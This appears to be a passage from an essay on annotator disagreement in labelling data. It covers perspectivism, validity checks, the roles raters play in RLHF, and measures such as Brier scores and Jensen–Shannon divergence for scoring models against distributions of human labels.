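In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) used sentences from medical texts to argue against the assumption that each sentence has one correct label. Workers chose which relation a sentence expressed between two terms. One sentence said that gadolinium agents "used for patients with severe renal failure show signs of" the disease nephrogenic systemic fibrosis. Some workers chose "cause" and others "side effect". The official definitions distinguish the two, but the sentence doesn't, so both labels are reasonable.

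Aroyo and Welty count how many workers chose each label and treat the counts as a vector. They measure a sentence's clarity by dividing the count for its most popular label by the square root of the sum of the squared counts, which gives the cosine between the vector and that label. A unanimous sentence scores 1. The fasting reply's three-to-two vote would score 3/√13, or 0.83. A system's mistakes count less on items with lower clarity.

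They also found that medical experts weren't clearly better than the crowd at this task, with an average accuracy of 0.79 against 0.81. One sentence was about a doctor who identified "the relationship between" haemophilia and a joint disease. Experts marked a causal relation because they knew there was one, although the task was to label what the sentence said, and it didn't state a cause.

That example also shows a weakness in Aroyo and Welty's larger claim that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative". Whether gadolinium agents cause the disease doesn't depend on how anyone reads the sentence, even though people can reasonably differ about what it expresses.

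*Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) explains that Barbara Plank introduced the term "human label variation" because "disagreement" could imply that someone is wrong. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which disagreement about inference persisted as they collected more ratings. Persistence alone doesn't prove that the raters' different readings are valid, because people who each answered inconsistently would also keep disagreeing.

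These arguments led to a programme called perspectivism. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, distinguish a weak version from a strong one. In the weak version, developers collect many views and may then combine them into one label. In the strong version, they keep all the labels through training and testing. Cabitza and colleagues argue that keeping all the labels preserves information about borderline cases and stops a majority's opinion from passing as objective advice. It also requires more raters and methods that can handle several labels, and it makes tests harder to score.

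Some of their evidence fits the traditional position equally well. In one study, 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images, and none matched the majority more than 89% of the time. Cabitza and colleagues conclude that the majority's labels represented few of the people who made them. But if each radiologist were right 85% of the time and they erred independently, the majority would be right about 99.9% of the time, and each radiologist would still disagree with it on roughly 15% of images. Diagnostic labels need to match the patient's condition, whether or not they represent the radiologists.

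### Does the label capture the concept?

Harvey and colleagues argue that researchers should judge labels as measurements. They describe four stages: defining the concept, turning the definition into instructions and a scale, applying them, and checking whether the results are reliable and valid. Agreement between raters is relevant only to the reliability check.

In an interview, one researcher described labelling trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Lawyers and witnesses interrupt one another, so coders couldn't tell whether to count a repeated remark about a woman's sex life once or several times. The team decided to label longer passages, expecting this to raise agreement. But the new labels didn't record repetition, which made them a worse measure of what the jury heard. A jury may give more weight to a remark it hears five times than to one it hears once.

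Researchers can detect such problems by checking four kinds of validity. Labels have content validity if the instructions cover the whole concept, convergent validity if the labels correlate with good measures of related things, predictive validity if they forecast what they should, and discriminant validity if they don't track something irrelevant. Harvey and colleagues cite work by Geva and colleagues, who could tell which worker had written examples in widely used language-understanding datasets. A system trained on those examples might learn the workers' habits instead of the skill.

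These checks have to come before any argument about whether a dissenting label is a mistake or reflects a different perspective. Nobody can settle that argument without defining what the label is supposed to measure.

### Can "valid disagreement" excuse careless work?

A low alpha does not by itself show that a task is subjective, though dataset builders may be tempted to say so and publish. Confusing instructions, tired workers and random clicking also produce disagreement, and a spread of labels looks much the same whether it comes from considered views or from carelessness. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), which favours keeping separate labels, concedes that doing so always raises the question of which differences are errors. Cabitza and colleagues also accept that some divergence comes from inattention or negligence, and list separating it from subjectivity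 as an open problem.

People can identify many errors without knowing the correct label. Harvey and colleagues point out that "strawberry" is wrong for a photograph of a tree even if nobody knows the species. Raters can also review their own explanations, as they did for Weber-Genzel and colleagues. Automatic methods were worse than people at finding errors in those data. After setting aside the least clear sentences, Aroyo and Welty flag workers who consistently disagree with the crowd and agree with no other worker. They report that their measures were more than 90% effective at identifying low-quality workers. The second condition protects workers in a minority who agree with one another, but not a worker who is the only member of that minority in the pool.

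In *Consistency is Key*, workers' inconsistency with themselves could explain most of their disagreement with each other. A builder who says that disagreement reflects different perspectives should therefore have to show it, with repeat ratings or with explanations that other people accept. Chew and colleagues' model of the parts of a label can help the builder decide which of these checks to run, if the study collects the data needed to separate those parts.

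### Whose judgement is a rater giving?

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes three roles that raters can have when developers train language models on their preferences.

Under extension, raters apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers don't have time to decide. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that they were aligning their model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants for the rating job who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Under evidence, raters help the designers learn about the facts or about what a community thinks. Coyne places Anthropic's early work here because it let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Under authority, raters have some right to decide. Coyne compares them to a small legislature and argues that this right requires a random or representative panel and a developer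 that has agreed to be bound by its decisions.

The two workers in the earlier example labelled 100 replies and agreed on 70, for a kappa of 0.35. If their job is to label replies as the company would, at least one of them was wrong on each of the other 30. Their average error rate is therefore at least 15%, and it is higher if both misread the company's wishes on any of the 70. The company can label the disputed replies itself and rewrite the instructions.

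If the workers' labels are evidence about medical facts, the same minimum error rate applies, but the company can't use its own preferences to decide which labels are correct. It needs better-informed raters or a larger number of raters. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of labels from five such workers would have a reliability of about 0.73.

If the company wants to know what its users think, agreement of 0.35 isn't a measure of error, because two careful people from a divided public could easily disagree that much. But two people are too few to represent its users.

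If the workers have authority, a kappa of 0.35 means that they would often vote differently from one another, but a narrow vote by a properly chosen panel can still be binding. Agreement doesn't create that authority, so two people from a crowdwork platform wouldn't have it even with a kappa of 0.95.

Coyne recommends against using agreement to validate labels that represent public preferences or exercise authority. That is right for agreement between raters, but a person's agreement with themselves still matters because it helps distinguish opinions and considered votes from random clicks.

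Many instructions don't tell raters which role they have. OpenAI asked its contractors to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves open whose standard of harm applies. Coyne suggests that such instructions may partly explain low agreement, which is plausible because some raters will guess at company policy while others give their own view. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning raters to questions that differ only in whose standard they name.

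### Four questions about the fasting reply

A label can record a fact, an opinion, the application of a rule or a choice between values. An answer to the company's question "Is this reply harmful?" could record any of these.

| What the label stands for | A clearer question | What low agreement suggests | What counts as truth | Evidence that would justify the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A checkable fact | Would a week's fast endanger this user? | Errors or missing information | The user's actual risk | Raters' accuracy on cases with known answers |
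| A population's opinion | What share of our adult users would object to this reply? | Divided opinion or careless answers | The share in that population at that time | A representative sample and repeat ratings |
| A rule applied | Does the reply advise fasting for over a day without medical supervision? | Mistakes or gaps in the rule | What the rule implies for this reply | Checked examples, and a separate test of the rule |
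| A value choice | Should the chatbot give such plans to adults who ask? | Conflicting values | No single truth, only a decision | Who decided, with what right and for what reasons |

Raters can disagree about a question that has only one correct answer, such as whether a patient has Parkinson's disease. Cabitza and colleagues cite a study in which raters disagreed about this diagnosis more than half the time, and group discussion didn't remove all of the disagreement. The spread of diagnoses can warn of uncertainty, but a later examination should count for more than the raters' vote. If the user who asked about fasting never mentioned their health, the correct answer may be "can't tell". Harvey and colleagues recommend offering raters that option because it separates replies that lack information from unclear instructions.

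Measuring how common an opinion is takes a large enough sample of raters. If 60% of users would object to a reply, a random sample of 100 has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and a sample of 15 has a margin of about 25. Aroyo and Welty found that 15 workers per sentence were enough for the spread of labels to stabilise, but they added up the labels across all the sentences. The split on any one sentence can still be very uncertain with that many workers. Cabitza and colleagues suggest at least 12 raters for a majority on a yes-or-no task to be statistically significant. With five raters, even a unanimous vote would occur 6% of the time if everyone flipped a coin.

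Labels that record opinions also need a date, because opinions can change. In one of Aroyo and Welty's examples, raters would have labelled Osama bin Laden differently in the 1990s than after 2001.

When raters apply a rule, the written standard determines the correct label, so a rater who privately dislikes the rule should still apply it. Röttger and colleagues' experiment with hate speech showed that detailed instructions can make raters agree. In an example from Aroyo and Welty, however, guidelines from 2002 told annotators to treat geographic relations as static. Under that rule, a sentence saying that Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital" places her in the capital. Annotators who followed the rule would agree on a label that was correct under the rule but wrong on the natural reading of where she was.

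Calling a value choice "ground truth" hides the fact that someone made a choice. Munir and colleagues cite work on "jury learning", in which a developer chooses the mix of people whose predicted votes decide whether a comment is toxic. Changing the mix changed 14% of the outcomes. The developer can't find out which jury is right by collecting more labels. Coyne thinks designers may reasonably settle matters of style themselves but should seek representative input on political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Who won is a checkable fact, so a panel could have authority only over whether the chatbot should answer. Once someone with a right to decide has made a choice like this, the company can write it down as a rule and measure how consistently raters apply it.

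Splitting a vague question into more specific ones can be more useful than collecting more answers to it. *Beyond Agreement* (Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger, 2025) describes a project by Arhin and colleagues that gave each toxic comment three labels. One recorded offensive words regardless of context, another allowed for interpretation, and a third recorded how the comment would sound coming from a member of the group it mentioned. Agreement didn't always improve, but the new labels matched existing toxicity classifiers better. This is only modest support for the labels' validity, because the classifiers learned from human labels.

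### Scoring a system without one correct label

When a label stands for divided opinion, the simplest fair test is to compare the system's probabilities with the shares of people who chose each label. Suppose 60% of people call the fasting reply harmful and the system gives a probability of 90%. The Manhattan distance adds up the gaps for each label, |0.9 − 0.6| + |0.1 − 0.4| = 0.6. A recent series of shared tasks called Learning with Disagreements uses this measure. The Brier score squares the gap for "harmful", which gives 0.3² = 0.09. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the people's distribution $P$ and the system's distribution $Q$ with their midpoint $M$:

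$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-ratio of the two distributions' probabilities, weighted by the first distribution's probabilities. For the fasting reply, it is 0.06 with natural logarithms. All three measures are zero when the distributions match.

The share of workers who give a reply a particular label is only an estimate. If the true share is 60% and five workers label each reply, even a system that predicts exactly 60% would have an average Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4 / 5 = 0.048. This minimum error is the counterpart of the score ceilings for single labels. A developer should subtract it from the result or report it alongside.

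Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, scored high-agreement and low-agreement questions separately. People had answered five yes-or-no questions about each of 300 posts that TikTok had removed, all connected with the 2024 election in the German state of Saxony. Ruiz and colleagues used majority labels and F1 for questions with an alpha of at least 0.667, Krippendorff's cut-off, and the Brier score and Jensen–Shannon divergence for the rest. The table gives F1 (higher is better) for the first two questions and Brier scores (lower is better) for the others. It covers the medium-sized and largest models in two families of open models, which newer models have since overtaken.

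| Question | Alpha | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | Qwen 2.5 VL 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it political? (F1) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Is it about Saxony? (F1) | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Is it mainly entertainment? (Brier) | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Is it intolerant? (Brier) | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Does it encourage reflection? (Brier) | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

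Ruiz and colleagues conclude that larger models do best where people agree, while medium-sized ones often match the spread of opinion better. The evidence is mixed. Both medium-sized models did better than their larger counterparts on intolerance, but the largest Qwen model did better than the medium one on the other two divisive questions.

A system that answered "50%" for every post could never score worse than 0.25 on this Brier measure, because no share of people is more than 0.5 away from 50%. Every model scored 0.26 or worse on the entertainment question, and only the largest Qwen model scored below 0.25 on the reflection question. Most of these scores therefore show little or no ability to predict how people would split, and a model could improve its score just by being less confident. Any test that compares models' predictions with the distribution of human answers should report the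 score of a constant guess like this as a baseline.

Ruiz and colleagues grouped questions by agreement, rather than individual posts. People probably disagreed about whether some posts were political, and other posts were no doubt plainly intolerant. Grouping posts by agreement would show this, but it would take more raters, because a post on which nearly everyone would agree can still get a three-to-two vote. F1 and Brier scores also have different scales, so the results can't show how much worse a system does on divisive questions.

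Sometimes several labels are correct for the same item. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) warns that the answer format can then distort an evaluation of an automated judge. If all raters think a reply deserves either a 3 or a 4 but must choose one, half may choose 3 and half 4, and a judge that gives a 4 will seem to disagree with half of them. Letting raters mark every score they consider acceptable avoids this problem.

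### Testing labels against outcomes

Some labels are valuable because they are supposed to predict or improve something. Thomas and colleagues argue that educational AI relies too heavily on agreement and could instead check whether labels relate to learning. In one study they describe, trainee tutors wrote what they would say to a student who had made a mistake and also answered multiple-choice questions on the same skill. Human grades for the written answers correlated with the multiple-choice scores at 0.42, compared with 0.41 for grades from GPT-4o and 0.48 for those from Google's LearnLM.

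The automated grades were therefore about as good as human ones by this test. With 88 trainees, the 95% confidence interval for the human correlation is about 0.23 to 0.58, so LearnLM's small lead is weak evidence that it grades better. Multiple-choice questions also measure whether a tutor can recognise a good response, which is easier than producing one.

Student learning is a more convincing outcome. Thomas and colleagues cite a trial of Tutor CoPilot, an AI system that suggests teaching strategies to human tutors. Tutors with access to the system used more of the strategies that experts recommend, such as asking guiding questions, and their students mastered more material. But the researchers didn't test whether students learned more when their tutors used a given strategy more often. The trial therefore supports the labels that identify each strategy only indirectly, although it is good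 evidence for the system. Thomas and colleagues found no example in educational AI of labels that were validated in one setting and then shown to work in another.

Higher agreement between raters is more persuasive when accuracy also rises. Thomas and colleagues describe work by Henkel and Hills in which raters chose the better of two student answers instead of grading each separately. For reading comprehension, agreement (alpha) rose from 0.66 to 0.80 and accuracy rose by 13%.

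Outcomes can't validate every label. The company could in principle learn how often users who follow its fasting advice become ill. That would help with the factual question, but it wouldn't determine how much risk an adult should be free to take.

### What a dataset should report

A dataset should state what its labels stand for and whose judgement they represent. It should include every rater's label for every item, with an anonymous code for each rater, so that other researchers can recalculate the statistics, look for groups among the raters and try other ways of combining the labels. It can also include an aggregated label for each item, but not in place of the individual labels.

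Readers also need to know how many people labelled each item, whether the same people labelled every item, how the builder recruited, trained and paid the raters, and what they saw on the screen. Cabitza and colleagues would add the raters' expertise, the time the work took and the reasons for discarding any data. Discarding data can remove whole groups. Munir and colleagues cite a finding that 42% of experiments excluded minorities during preprocessing by dropping categories with few people in them.

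James recommends reporting every agreement statistic with a confidence interval and a measure of how widely the labels spread. For example, the company's two batches both had 92% agreement on 100 replies, with an interval of about 85% to 96%. But a standard large-sample formula gives a 95% interval for kappa of 0.73 to 0.95 in the stress-test batch and −0.07 to 0.65 in the everyday batch. The everyday kappa of 0.29 is therefore compatible with anything from chance to what Landis and Koch would call substantial agreement. A useful report would also give the prevalence of each label, a second statistic such as Gwet's AC1, and the agreement on each label separately. For numerical scores, it would instead name the form of the ICC and give the item, rater and residual variances.

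Finally, some raters should label some items twice. Harvey and colleagues note that researchers haven't agreed on how long to wait between rounds, so the report should give the interval. If self-agreement is around 75%, even 100 repeated labels would estimate it to within about nine percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if they came from only a few people. That is enough to tell whether raters mostly stick to their judgements or often contradict themselves.
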